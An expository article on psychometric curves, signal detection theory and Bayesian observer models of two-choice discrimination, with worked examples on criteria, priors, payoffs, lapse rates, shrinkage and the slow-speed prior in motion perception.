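# Psychometric curves and the Bayesian observer: two-choice discrimination in people and machines

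## Two-choice experiments and the S-shaped curve

A psychometric function is a curve that relates a physical property of a stimulus, such as its weight or brightness, to the probability that an observer gives a particular answer about it. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on physical stimuli, has relied on such curves since the nineteenth century. When the observer has only two answers to choose from, the curve usually looks like a stretched S. It is flat near 0 where one answer is obvious and near 1 where the other is. It climbs in between because the same person sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other to the same stimulus.

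The Bayesian observer is a model of the S-shaped curve's position and slope. In the model, an observer receives a noisy measurement of the stimulus, weighs it against what was likely beforehand, and uses a rule to choose an answer based on the result. Psychologists developed the model for people and animals, and researchers now also apply it to artificial systems. The noise is the oldest part of the model and goes back to Gustav Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860).

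### From the first trial to the plotted curve

Fechner studied how well people tell lifted weights apart. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its article on signal detection theory, illustrates his reasoning with a person who holds 20 grams in one hand and 18 grams in the other and says which feels heavier. Over many repetitions, the person occasionally picks the 18-gram weight. Fechner attributed these errors to variation in sensation rather than to guessing. Carl Friedrich Gauss had shown that repeated measurements of a physical quantity scatter around the true value in a bell-shaped (normal, or Gaussian) distribution. Fechner supposed that sensations scatter in the same way, so the lighter weight sometimes really does feel heavier. Although nobody can observe a sensation directly, one can calculate from the share of errors how far apart the two average sensations lie, in units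 of the scatter's standard deviation. According to Link, in *Rediscovering the Past* (1994), this was the first theory of mental judgment to apply Gaussian error to human discrimination, and it was later forgotten.

In a simple experiment of this kind, a short line appears on a screen, leaning one degree either to the right (cue A, at +1) or to the left (cue B, at -1), and the participant must say which. The participant's perception of tilt is noisy, with a standard deviation of one degree. These three numbers make up the running example. The units hardly matter, because the stimulus could also be a tone or a weight.

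Here, a "cue" is always one of the two alternatives that the observer must tell apart, and a signal such as touch is a "source of evidence". Elsewhere in perception research, "cue" often means a signal that carries information about some quantity. For instance, people can judge an object's size by both sight and touch, and psychologists call merging the two "cue combination".

Two stimuli yield only two points on the curve, so the experimenter adds other tilts. In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter fixes a handful of levels in advance, say seven tilts from -3 to +3 degrees, and shows each of them 50 times. On each trial a line flashes up and the participant presses "A" or "B" (there is no key for "don't know"). After 350 trials the experimenter calculates the proportion of "A" answers at each tilt, plots the seven proportions against tilt and fits a smooth curve to them. This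 is an ordinary amount of data. *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions* (Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann, 2005) puts the typical range at 50 to 1,000 trials per curve. With only 50 trials per tilt, a measured proportion whose true value is 0.84 will typically be off by about five percentage points by chance.

The vertical axis of this plot shows the share of "A" answers, not the share of correct ones. At a tilt of zero, neither answer is correct. Two quantities summarise the curve. The point of subjective equality is the stimulus at which both answers are equally frequent. The just noticeable difference is the change in the stimulus that takes the observer to a set level of performance, often 75%. It is smaller when the curve is steeper.

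### What noise does and what the criterion does

The S-shape follows from two assumptions. On each trial the stimulus s produces an internal measurement x, which equals s plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The observer answers "A" whenever x lies above a fixed value k, the criterion. The probability of an "A" answer is therefore the probability that the noise exceeds k - s:

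P("A") = P(s + noise > k) = P(noise > k - s) = Φ((s - k)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and the last step uses the symmetry of the bell curve. As the stimulus grows, the bell curve of possible measurements shifts to the right. The share of "A" answers rises slowly while only the curve's tail lies beyond k, fastest as its middle crosses k, and slowly again once most of the curve is past k.

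At s = k the formula gives Φ(0), which is one half at any noise level, so the criterion alone sets the point of subjective equality. Changing k shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. The noise sets the steepness, and the slope at the midpoint is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ, so doubling the noise halves the slope. Raising the share of "A" answers from 50% to 75% takes an increase in s of 0.67σ. The formula gives the following values for the running example with k = 0 and for two altered observers.

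| Stimulus s | k = 0, σ = 1 | k = 0.5, σ = 1 | k = 0, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 2% "A" | 1% "A" | 16% "A" |
| -1 (cue B) | 16% | 7% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| +1 (cue A) | 84% | 69% | 69% |
| +2 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

With k = 0 and σ = 1, the observer answers correctly on 84% of trials with either cue. Both altered observers identify cue A correctly only 69% of the time, one because it is reluctant to answer "A" and the other because its perception is poorer. More trials with cue A could not distinguish them, so the experimenter needs the rest of the curve, or at least the answers to cue B.

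Fitting the curve means finding k and σ. If z(P) is the inverse of Φ, the formula becomes z(P) = (s - k)/σ, a straight line that crosses zero at k and has slope 1/σ. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function* (1999), trace this method to Fechner, who proposed transforming the proportions this way and fitting a regression line to them. Software today instead searches for the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. Some researchers replace Φ with another S-shaped function, such as the logistic, but Kuss and colleagues point out that the estimates of threshold and slope rarely differ much from one function to another.

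The derivation also assumes that the noise is equally large at every stimulus level. This is a reasonable simplification for two cues that lie close together, but over wide ranges it is false for many kinds of stimulus. Weber's law states that the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the stimulus's intensity, so a person who can just tell 20 grams from 22 should need about 220 grams to notice a change from 200. The law holds approximately for brightness, size, weight, speed and loudness, according to the psychologist Michael Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*. One explanation is that the noise itself grows with intensity. Another is that the average internal response follows the logarithm of the stimulus while the noise stays constant. The lecture slides of NYU's *Statistical Decision Theory + Signal Detection Theory* (2024) show that both schemes, and others,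 predict the same discrimination performance, so we can't tell which is correct from Weber's law alone.

### Naming one stimulus and comparing two

In the tilt experiment, the participant sees one line per trial and classifies it using a criterion held in memory. Fechner's participants held two weights and compared them. Researchers have called both procedures "two-alternative forced choice", which can cause confusion because a comparison is affected by noise from two stimuli, while a classification is affected by noise from only one.

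The theory of comparison took its general form in 1927, when Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out what happens when two fluctuating impressions meet in one judgment. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, called the impression that a stimulus produces its "discriminal process" and the standard deviation of that impression its "discriminal dispersion". His law reads

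S₁ - S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² - 2rσ₁σ₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the average impressions of the two stimuli, x₁₂ is the z-value of the proportion of judgments that put stimulus 1 above stimulus 2, σ₁ and σ₂ are the two dispersions, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. A judge of handwriting who happens to be in a generous mood will overrate both specimens at once, which makes r positive. If one specimen looks worse because its neighbour looks good, r is negative.

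In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, the fluctuations are independent and equally large, so the square root reduces to √2 σ, or about 1.41σ. When someone compares a test line with a reference line at tilt 0, and both are equally noisy, the curve is Φ(s/(√2 σ)). This curve is shallower than the naming curve by a factor of √2, so the change in tilt needed to go from 50% to 75% grows from 0.67σ to 0.95σ.

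Comparing can also be easier than naming. If each trial shows cue A and cue B side by side and the participant picks out A, the two stimuli differ by 2, whereas in naming each cue is only 1 away from the criterion. The distance doubles but the noise grows only by a factor of 1.41, so accuracy rises from 84% to Φ(2/1.41), or 92%. Landy's general rule is that an ideal observer's sensitivity is √2 times higher with a pair of stimuli than with a single one. Real participants deviate somewhat from this rule. Many favour one of the two positions or time intervals, although experimenters often choose paired presentation because it is supposed to be free of bias.

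Thurstone added more to Fechner than the factor of √2. His law contains no physical measurement of the stimulus, so it applies to the excellence of handwriting or to opinions on public issues as readily as to weights. Without such a measurement there is also no objectively right answer, and Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* explains that the law uses proportions of similar judgments rather than correct ones.

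### Guesses and lapses

People also blink, daydream and press the wrong key. Such a lapse produces an answer that has nothing to do with the stimulus, and it keeps the curve from reaching 0 or 1 however extreme the stimulus becomes. The full psychometric function makes room for this with two more parameters:

Ψ(s) = γ + (1 - γ - λ) F(s)

F is the S-shaped function from before, which is Φ((s - k)/σ) in the running example. The guess rate γ is the height of the lower plateau, and the lapse rate λ is the distance between the upper plateau and 1.

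Kuss and colleagues derive the formula by mixing two kinds of trial. Suppose the observer lapses on 4% of trials and then picks a key at random, while the other 96% follow F. Half of the random answers are "A", which puts the lower plateau at 0.02 and the upper one at 0.98, so γ and λ are both 0.02. Many experimenters instead plot the share of correct answers in a forced-choice task. With two alternatives, even an attentive observer who perceives nothing is right half the time, so γ is 0.5 (1/a for a alternatives). In a two-choice task, λ is half the frequency of lapses because a random answer is wrong half the time, so lapsing on 4% of trials again gives λ = 0.02.

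Ignoring a lapse rate of even 2% can badly distort the estimate of the noise. In the running example, these lapses lower the share of "A" answers from 84% to 83% at s = +1 and from 99.9% to 97.9% at s = +3. An analyst who assumes that nobody lapses would have to raise σ from 1 to about 1.5 to fit that one outer point, which would make the curve a third less steep.

Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, worked through such a case with data from an observer in a visual detection task who had completed six blocks of 50 trials, except for one last trial at the strongest stimulus. Every earlier answer at that level was correct, and the fitted slope was 1.045. They then supposed that the observer blinks on the last trial and guesses wrongly. The proportion correct at the strongest stimulus falls from 1.00 to 0.98, and with λ fixed at zero, this one error in 300 trials almost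 halves the fitted slope, to 0.560. This happens because the fit is the curve that makes the data most probable. An error at the strongest stimulus is extremely improbable under a curve that is almost at 1 there, so the entire fitted curve becomes flatter. When Wichmann and Hill let λ vary, its fitted value was 0.014 and the slope barely changed, at 1.062.

This example has an unusually remote last point, so they also ran 672,000 simulated experiments with more ordinary arrangements of stimuli. With λ fixed at zero, the estimated slope was up to 30% too low. Collecting more data left the bias as large but shrank the margins of error around the wrong value. Allowing λ to vary between 0 and 0.06 removed most of the bias. However, the fitted λ is a poor estimate of how often a person lapses, because only the few lapses at extreme stimuli noticeably affect the data. This is a reason for caution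 when researchers infer a strategy from lapses.

Fitting the curve also assumes that trials are independent and that the probabilities stay constant. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, note that attention drifts, people tire, and answers depend on earlier trials. The measured proportions then vary more than they would for independent coin flips with fixed odds, and the usual error bars are too narrow. They add a parameter to the model to account for the extra variation.

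### Sensitivity and criterion from hits and false alarms

Fechner and Thurstone had a theory of noise but paid little attention to the observer's willingness to give one answer rather than the other. Signal detection theory added this in the 1950s, drawing on statistical decision theory and on engineers' work on detecting radar signals. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, brought it into psychology by analysing how people detect a faint light against a uniform background. They proposed that the observer always has some graded amount of evidence and must decide how much is enough, whereas the older view held that a light was either above or below a person's sensory threshold. A companion paper, *The human use of information--I*, reported two experiments in which observers tended toward the behaviour that would maximise their expected gain. In their 1966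 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, David Green and John Swets brought the theory together and criticised the traditional methods for mixing up what people can perceive with what they are inclined to report.

The theory needs only two stimuli and two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of "A" answers when cue A was present, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of "A" answers when cue B was present. (This F is a single number, unlike the function F(s) above.) From them follow

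d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average measurements for the two cues, in units of the noise. The value c is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point midway between them, in the same units. Both can be calculated from the curve. In the running example, z(H) = (1 - k)/σ and z(F) = (-1 - k)/σ. Their difference is d' = 2/σ, which does not depend on k, and minus half their sum is c = k/σ. With k = 0 and σ = 1, the hit rate is 0.84 and the false-alarm rate is 0.16, so d' = 2 and c = 0.

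These measures distinguish the table's two altered observers, who both have a hit rate of 69%. The reluctant observer has a false-alarm rate of 7%, which gives d' = 2 and c = 0.5, so perception is as good as before but the criterion has shifted. The noisy observer has a false-alarm rate of 31%, which gives d' = 1 and c = 0.

Percent correct can mislead here because it depends on response bias as well as sensitivity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test who must say whether they have seen a face before. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and the other has rates of 0.98 and 0.50. They score 84% and 74% correct, but d' is about 2 for both, so their memories are about equally good. The second person scores lower because they say "old" more readily (c is about -1). Such conclusions hold only if the theory is right to assume two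 bell curves of equal width.

With real data, d' and c are calculated from counts. Landy's example has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 no-signal trials. The rates are 0.783 and 0.35, their z-values are 0.784 and -0.385, and d' is 1.17. The formula for c gives -0.20, a slight bias towards "yes". (Landy counts the criterion from the average of the no-signal measurements, so his figure is 0.385 and the neutral value is d'/2.) If a participant makes no errors on one of the stimuli, one z-value is infinite. A common fix is to add half a trial to each of the four counts.

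An experimenter can test the assumption of two equal bell curves by shifting the observer's criterion with instructions or rewards, or by collecting confidence ratings and treating each level as a separate criterion. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate for every criterion produces the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. When both axes are converted to z-values, the points lie on a straight line, with a slope of 1 if both stimuli are equally noisy. Unequal noise gives a different slope, and real data often show one. Theories in which the observer either detects the signal or guesses predict straight segments on the untransformed axes, and psychologists have argued for decades over which shape fits better. The area under the curve also links naming a single stimulus to comparing two, because it equals the proportion correct that an unbiased observer would reach with both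 stimuli in view, which is again 92% in the running example.

### What the observer expects

Nothing so far explains why an observer would choose one criterion over another. Landy describes a person who looks down a foggy street, hears something like footsteps and makes out a vague shape. Whether to conclude that someone is coming depends on how well these impressions fit a person and how well they fit an empty street. It also depends on whether a friend had promised to arrive around then.

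The prior is the probability that the observer gives each possibility before the measurement. The likelihood of a possibility is how probable the measurement would be if that possibility were true. It comes from the same bell curves as before, which the experimenter uses to predict measurements from a known cue and the observer uses to judge which cue produced a known measurement. The posterior is the probability the observer gives each possibility after combining the prior and the likelihood. An observer who wants to be right as often as possible chooses the answer with the higher posterior. For two equally noisy cues, this rule amounts to comparing the measurement with a criterion whose position depends on the prior. Rewards and penalties can also move the criterion. For example, an airport baggage screener should stop a suitcase on weak evidence because missing a bomb does far more harm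 than a needless search.

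## The Bayesian observer: how a prior moves the curve

The idea that people perceive by combining incomplete evidence with expectations is about as old as Fechner's experiments. In the 1860s, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described seeing as a kind of inference. *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (2004), a review of how people recognise objects, takes up his idea in statistical form and cites a 1996 volume by David Knill and Whitman Richards for it. Computer vision researchers were already using such statistics to extract information from images. In the 1990s and 2000s, perception researchers began to write down a prior and likelihood for a task, calculate what an ideal observer would answer, and compare those answers with people's.

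### From Bayes' rule to a criterion

Let cue A lie at +μ and cue B at -μ, with noise of standard deviation σ around both, and let π be the prior probability of A. In the running example, μ = σ = 1. Suppose the participant has learned that 80% of the lines lean to the right, so π = 0.8.

A trial produces the measurement x. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each cue is its likelihood times its prior, divided by the overall probability of measuring x:

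P(A | x) = p(x | A) π / p(x)

P(B | x) = p(x | B) (1 - π) / p(x)

Dividing the first line by the second removes p(x), which is the same in both. What remains is the posterior odds, equal to the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Taking the natural logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log odds = log[p(x | A)/p(x | B)] + log[π/(1 - π)]

The likelihoods come from the two bell curves. The height of a bell curve at x is a constant times exp(-(x - mean)²/(2σ²)), and the constant cancels because both cues are equally noisy. The first term is therefore

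[(x + μ)² - (x - μ)²]/(2σ²)

When we expand the squares, x² and μ² drop out and leave 4μx/(2σ²), so the posterior log odds are

L = 2μx/σ² + log[π/(1 - π)]

The evidence is proportional to the measurement x, with slope 2μ/σ², so a given measurement provides more evidence when the cues are far apart or the noise is low. *Bayesian Models of Perception and Action* (Ma, Kording and Goldreich, 2022) gives the general version for any two equally noisy stimuli, where x is the measurement's distance from their midpoint and 2μ is the distance between them.

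Suppose the participant's measurement is -0.5, which is closer to cue B. The evidence contributes -1 to the log odds and the prior contributes log 4, or 1.39. The sum is 0.39, which corresponds to a 60% probability that the line leaned right (A). With equal priors, the same measurement would give a probability of only 27%.

To maximise is to give the answer with the higher posterior every time. This produces the most correct answers because the chance of being right on a trial equals the posterior probability of the answer chosen. The maximiser answers "A" whenever L is above zero. Solving for x gives the criterion:

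x > k, where k = -(σ²/2μ) log[π/(1 - π)]

With π = 0.8, k is -0.69, so the observer calls a line right-leaning even if its measured tilt is up to 0.69 degrees to the left.

The last step moves from one trial to many. Because the rule is a fixed criterion, averaging over the noise gives the choice curve from the previous section, P("A") = Φ((s - k)/σ), with k now filled in:

P("A") = Φ(s/σ + (σ/2μ) log[π/(1 - π)])

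This holds for every tilt the experimenter might show, including those the observer does not expect. The observer interprets each measurement as coming from +1 or -1, but the average over the noise depends only on the true s and on k.

At a tilt of +1, the observer with the 80% prior answers "A" 95% of the time, against 84% with equal priors. At 0 the figures are 76% and 50%, and at -1 they are 38% and 16%. The prior shifts the whole curve 0.69 degrees to the left without changing its slope. The observer identifies cue B correctly only 62% of the time instead of 84%, but B is rare, so overall accuracy rises from 84% to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 62%, or 89%. Sensitivity (d') is still 2 because the prior doesn't change how well the observer can tell the cues apart.

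The single cut-off depends on the noise being equal with and without a signal. Otherwise, the x² terms don't cancel and the log odds follow a parabola. In an exercise that Ma and colleagues set, measurements have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 when a signal is present, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when it is absent. With equal priors, the best rule is to report a signal when x is above 1.56 or below -2.31. A strongly negative measurement favours the signal because measurements almost never fall that far below 0 when the signal is absent.

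### The posterior and the choice curve

The posterior probability also follows an S-shaped curve, and it is easy to confuse with the choice curve. Converting the log odds back into a probability gives

P(A | x) = 1/(1 + e^(-L))

which is the logistic function. With equal priors in the running example, the posterior for A is 12% at x = -1, 50% at x = 0 and 88% at x = +1. The choice curve passes through 16%, 50% and 84% at the same three numbers.

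The posterior curve shows the observer's belief on a single trial, given a measurement that the experimenter never sees. The choice curve shows how often the observer chooses an answer over many trials, given the stimulus. If a measurement gives a posterior of 60% for A, a maximiser answers "A" every time that measurement occurs, while an observer who picks answers at random in proportion to the posterior answers "A" on 60% of those occasions. A later section compares the two strategies.

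The curves lie close together here only because of the numbers in the example. With the cues at +3 and -3 and the noise still at 1, the posterior at x = 1 rises to 99.8%, because a measurement of 1 is now far more probable under A than under B, but at s = 1 the observer still answers "A" 84% of the time. Fitting a logistic function to someone's choices is therefore a convenient way to draw a curve, but the fitted curve doesn't show the person's beliefs.

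Ma and colleagues propose the absolute size of the log odds as a measure of confidence, which the answer alone does not provide. Log odds of 0.1 and of 3 lead to the same answer with very different certainty. A prior can lower confidence as well as raise it. If the evidence contributes 0.3 in favour of A and the prior contributes 0.4 in favour of B, the observer answers "B" with a confidence of 0.1.

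### Unequal payoffs

People do not always aim to be right as often as possible. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two people who both think there is a 30% chance of rain. The first assigns a loss of 90 to getting soaked, 10 to getting slightly damp under an umbrella, and 5 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 for taking the umbrella and 0.3 × 90 = 27 for leaving it. The second person's losses are 40, 20 and 10, so the expected loss is 13 for taking it and 12 for leaving it. Only the first person should carry an umbrella, although both have the same posterior.

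The same calculation applies to the tilt task. Let G_A be how much better off the observer is for answering "A" instead of "B" when the cue is A, and let G_B be the corresponding gain from answering "B" when the cue is B. Each gain includes both the reward for being right and any penalty for being wrong. Answering "A" has the higher expected payoff when P(A | x) G_A exceeds P(B | x) G_B. Taking logarithms and solving for x as before gives

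k = -(σ²/2μ) {log[π/(1 - π)] + log(G_A/G_B)}

Payoffs thus enter the rule in the same way as priors, and *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes that their effects on the best criterion add. If both cues are equally common but a correct "A" earns four times as much as a correct "B", the criterion k is again -0.69. If A is four times as common and a correct "B" earns four times as much, the two effects cancel and k is 0. For the baggage screener, the prior and the payoffs shift the criterion in opposite directions. Suppose one suitcase in a hundred holds a bomb, and catching it is worth a thousand times as much as sparing an innocent passenger a search. The prior contributes -4.6 and the payoffs 6.9, so on the running example's scale k is -1.16, and the screener should stop even some suitcases that look more like innocent ones than like ones holding a bomb.

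Real observers shift their criterion in the direction the formula prescribes. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* analyses work on monkeys in which a larger reward for one answer shifts the choice curve sideways, so that the animal gives that answer more often. Human participants usually shift their criterion too little. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports criterion shifts from both expectations and rewards, with about 200 people per condition, and in every condition the average shift was smaller than the one that would have earned the most. There is more than one possible explanation for such a shortfall, since a participant who only partly trusted the stated odds would also place the criterion too close to neutral.

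### Telling a prior from a shifted criterion

Suppose an experimenter measures a single choice curve with a midpoint of -0.69 and noise of 1. The participant may expect A on 80% of trials, or may expect A on two thirds of trials and value a correct "A" twice as highly as a correct "B". The participant may instead answer "A" out of habit in doubtful cases, without calculating anything. Or the participant's eyes might add 0.69 degrees to every tilt, with the criterion at zero. All of these observers produce the curve Φ(s + 0.69), so the experimenter cannot tell them apart by collecting more trials under the same conditions.

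For two-choice tasks, Ma and colleagues recommend estimating the prior from the data instead of assuming that it equals the true frequency of the cues, because even a difference in the effort of pressing the two keys acts like a prior.

Signal detection theory can describe all these observers because it lets the criterion lie anywhere. The Bayesian account is more restrictive because, for a given prior and payoffs, the distance of k from the neutral point must grow with σ². If σ doubles to 2 in the running example, k must move from -0.69 to -2.77. Measured in units of the noise, the shift doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the equivalent rule that the best criterion in noise units is the log prior ratio divided by d'.

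The table below shows the best criterion for π = 0.8 at three noise levels. The last column gives the accuracy of an observer who keeps the criterion at -0.69 at every noise level.

| Noise σ | Best k | "A" at +1 | "A" at 0 | "A" at -1 | Accuracy with best k | Accuracy with k = -0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.17 | 99% | 64% | 5% | 98% | 95% |
| 1 | -0.69 | 95% | 76% | 38% | 89% | 89% |
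| 2 | -2.77 | 97% | 92% | 81% | 81% | 75% |

At σ = 2, the observer with the fixed criterion would do better to ignore the lines and always answer "A", which is right on 80% of trials. The maximiser almost always answers "A", and using the lines improves its accuracy by just over one percentage point compared with always doing so. Ma and colleagues describe the same behaviour in someone who guesses eye colour in a region where brown eyes are more common than blue. When the other person is nearby, the guess depends mostly on what the observer can see. The regional frequency has more influence as the distance grows, until "brown" is the best guess for anyone that far away.

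A test of the Bayesian account therefore has to vary the noise, but this isn't enough if the priors and payoffs are equal. The formula then puts k at the midpoint for every σ, so a Bayesian and someone with a fixed criterion behave identically. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* requires a task asymmetric enough that an ideal observer would move the criterion when uncertainty changes. The observer must also know how noisy the measurement is, because someone who underestimates the noise will move the criterion too little even with the right prior.

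The formula for k also means that the criterion shifts by the noise variance times the average slope of the log prior between the cues, in the direction that favours the more probable cue. The log prior rises by log[π/(1 - π)] from cue B to cue A, a distance of 2μ, so its average slope is log[π/(1 - π)]/(2μ), or 1.39/2 = 0.69 in the example.

### A prior over a whole range

Outside the laboratory, a tilt or a speed can take any value, so the observer needs a prior over all possible values. This prior is usually another bell curve, with mean ν and standard deviation γ. In *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023) set out what this prior implies for an observer who estimates one stimulus or compares two.

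After a measurement x, the logarithm of the posterior for a stimulus value s is, apart from a constant,

-(x - s)²/(2σ²) - (s - ν)²/(2γ²)

The first term penalises values far from the measurement and the second penalises values far from the prior mean. The sum is a downward parabola in s, so the posterior is again a bell curve. Its peak lies where the derivative is zero, that is, where (x - s)/σ² = (s - ν)/γ². Solving for s gives the estimate

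ŝ = αx + (1 - α)ν, with α = γ²/(γ² + σ²)

Manning and colleagues call α the shrinkage factor. The estimate is a weighted average of the measurement and the prior mean, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on the measurement. With a prior centred on 0, a prior standard deviation of 1.5 and a noise variance of 0.75, α is 2.25/3, or 0.75, so a measurement of 3 gives an estimate of 2.25. If the noise variance were 0.5, α would be 0.82 and the estimate 2.45. An observer who combines two sources of evidence, such as sight and touch, weights them by the same kind of formula.

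Choosing the peak as the estimate, like maximising, has to be justified by a loss function, which assigns a penalty to every combination of estimate and true value. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best estimate is the posterior mean. If it is proportional to the size of the error, the best estimate is the median, which has half the posterior probability on either side. If every error carries the same penalty, however small the error, the best estimate is the peak. These three estimates coincide for a bell curve, so the choice among these loss functions makes no difference here. They differ when the posterior is lopsided or has two peaks. With two peaks, the mean can fall on a value between them that the observer considers improbable, and a small change in the measurement can move the highest peak from one side to the other.

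Over many trials with the same stimulus s, the measurement has mean s and standard deviation σ, so the estimate has mean αs + (1 - α)ν and standard deviation ασ. Shrinkage biases the estimates toward the prior mean ν whenever s differs from ν, but it also makes them less variable. If the observer's prior matches the actual distribution of stimuli, the lower variability reduces the average squared error by more than the bias increases it, and the average squared error is as small as possible.

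The same prior sets the criterion when the observer only has to say whether a line leans right or left. The observer answers "right" when ŝ is positive, which happens when x exceeds -σ²ν/γ². With ν = 0.5 and γ = 1, the criterion is -0.5 at σ = 1 and -2 at σ = 2. The slope of the log prior at zero is ν/γ², so the shift is again the slope times the noise variance. If the prior mean is zero, the criterion stays at zero. Shrinkage then pulls every estimate towards the vertical without changing its sign, so we cannot detect it from left-or-right answers.

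### Comparing two stimuli under a prior

Experimenters often measure a prior by asking people to compare two stimuli, because numerical estimates and dial settings add movement errors to perceptual errors. In this task, the ideal observer measures both stimuli, shrinks each measurement towards the prior mean and picks the larger estimate.

Let the stimuli be s₁ and s₂, with noise standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and shrinkage factors α₁ and α₂. The difference between the two estimates is itself normally distributed. Its mean is the difference between the two average estimates, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The probability that the observer judges the second stimulus larger is the probability that this difference is positive:

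P("2 larger") = Φ( [α₂s₂ + (1 - α₂)ν - α₁s₁ - (1 - α₁)ν] / √(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²) )

Manning and colleagues illustrate the comparison with two stimuli of size 3, noise variances of 0.75 and 0.5, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. These are the values used above, so the average estimates are 2.25 and 2.45. The ratio of their difference, 0.20, to the combined standard deviation, √(0.42 + 0.33) or 0.87, is 0.235. Since Φ(0.235) is 0.59, the observer judges the less noisy stimulus larger about 59% of the time, even though the two are the same size. The less noisy stimulus needs to be only 2.75 to look equal to the noisier one at 3.

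The two terms containing ν are zero here because the prior mean is zero, but in general they matter. If the prior mean were 3, both average estimates would be 3 and the observer would choose each stimulus half the time. A prior mean of 5 pulls both estimates upwards, and it pulls the noisier stimulus's estimate more strongly. The average estimate is then 3.50 for the noisier stimulus and 3.36 for the other, so the observer judges the less noisy one larger only 44% of the time.

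When both stimuli are equally noisy, the prior drops out of the formula. The terms with ν cancel, and so does the common factor α, leaving Φ((s₂ - s₁)/(√2 σ)). This is the comparison curve that the previous section derived without a prior. So for a Gaussian prior and constant noise, comparisons between equally noisy stimuli measure the noise but not the prior. Manning and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to use pairs that differ in reliability, which is one divided by the noise variance.

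An experimenter can use the two kinds of pair together to recover the prior's shape. In the example, the experimenter would learn from equally noisy pairs that the noise variances are 0.75 and 0.5, and from the unequal pair that 3 and 2.75 look the same. On average, each estimate equals its stimulus plus the noise variance times the slope of the log prior, so the slope must satisfy 3 + 0.75 × slope = 2.75 + 0.5 × slope. This gives a slope of -1, which matches the slope of this prior's logarithm at 2.25, where both estimates lie. By repeating the procedure at other sizes, the experimenter could trace the whole prior without assuming that it is a bell curve.

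Many quantities in nature take extreme values more often than a bell curve allows. Manning and colleagues represent priors for such quantities as a sum of several bell curves. One of their examples adds a narrow curve with standard deviation 0.6 to a broad one with standard deviation 2, both centred on 0 and equally weighted. With a noise variance of 0.5, the posterior mean is 43% closer to 0 than the measurement when the measurement is 0.5, but only 13% closer when it is 3. A large measurement almost certainly came from the broad component, which pulls the estimate only weakly toward 0. Each added component brings three more parameters, so fitting the prior reliably may take far more data.

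### The prior for slow speeds

Motion perception is the theory's best-known application. People tend to see a low-contrast moving pattern as slower than a high-contrast one moving at the same speed, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, derived this error from the assumptions that measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. Their prior over velocities is a bell curve centred on zero. A low-contrast image leaves the speed less certain, so the same prior pulls the estimate further towards zero.

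Their model works directly on the changing brightness of the image. For motion along one dimension, it multiplies the true speed by a shrinkage factor of C/(C + r²), where C is the sum of the squared brightness gradients in the image and r is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the prior's. Gradients are proportional to contrast, so C is proportional to the square of contrast. If C is nine times r² for a high-contrast pattern, the observer sees the pattern move at 90% of its true speed. Cutting the contrast to a third makes C equal to r², and the perceived speed falls to 50% of the true speed.

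The prior also explains errors in perceived direction. A moving straight edge seen through a small window reveals only the part of its motion at right angles to itself, so each side of a moving shape is compatible with many velocities. When a thin, slanted rhombus moves horizontally, people see its motion correctly at high contrast, but at low contrast it seems to drift diagonally. Its two pairs of sides have similar orientations, so together they constrain the velocity poorly. At low contrast, a slower, diagonal motion fits the imprecise evidence almost as well as the true motion, and the prior favours the slower one. The sides of a fat rhombus differ more in orientation and constrain the velocity better, so people see horizontal motion at both contrasts.

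Weiss and colleagues showed three people low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a mouse. As the rhombuses got fatter, the reported direction shifted gradually from diagonal to horizontal, and the model matched the data closely. Weiss and colleagues also compared the model with published data on patterns made of two overlapping gratings, for which earlier researchers had proposed separate rules in different conditions. The ratio r was the only free parameter of the velocity estimate, and they set it by hand for each experiment. Changing r by a factor of ten in either direction altered the predicted size of the rhombus illusion, but no value made the model predict that people would see the thin rhombus more accurately than the fat one. The case for the model is stronger because data showing that pattern would have contradicted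 it.

The basic model matched the pattern of the results better than their exact values. In one experiment, the perceived speed of the fainter grating depended on the ratio of the two contrasts and hardly at all on their overall level. The model predicted a differently shaped curve and some dependence on the overall level. It came closer when Weiss and colleagues made perceived contrast a nonlinear function of physical contrast. They also acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for a Gaussian prior. Average percepts could not provide it, because the estimate depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations.

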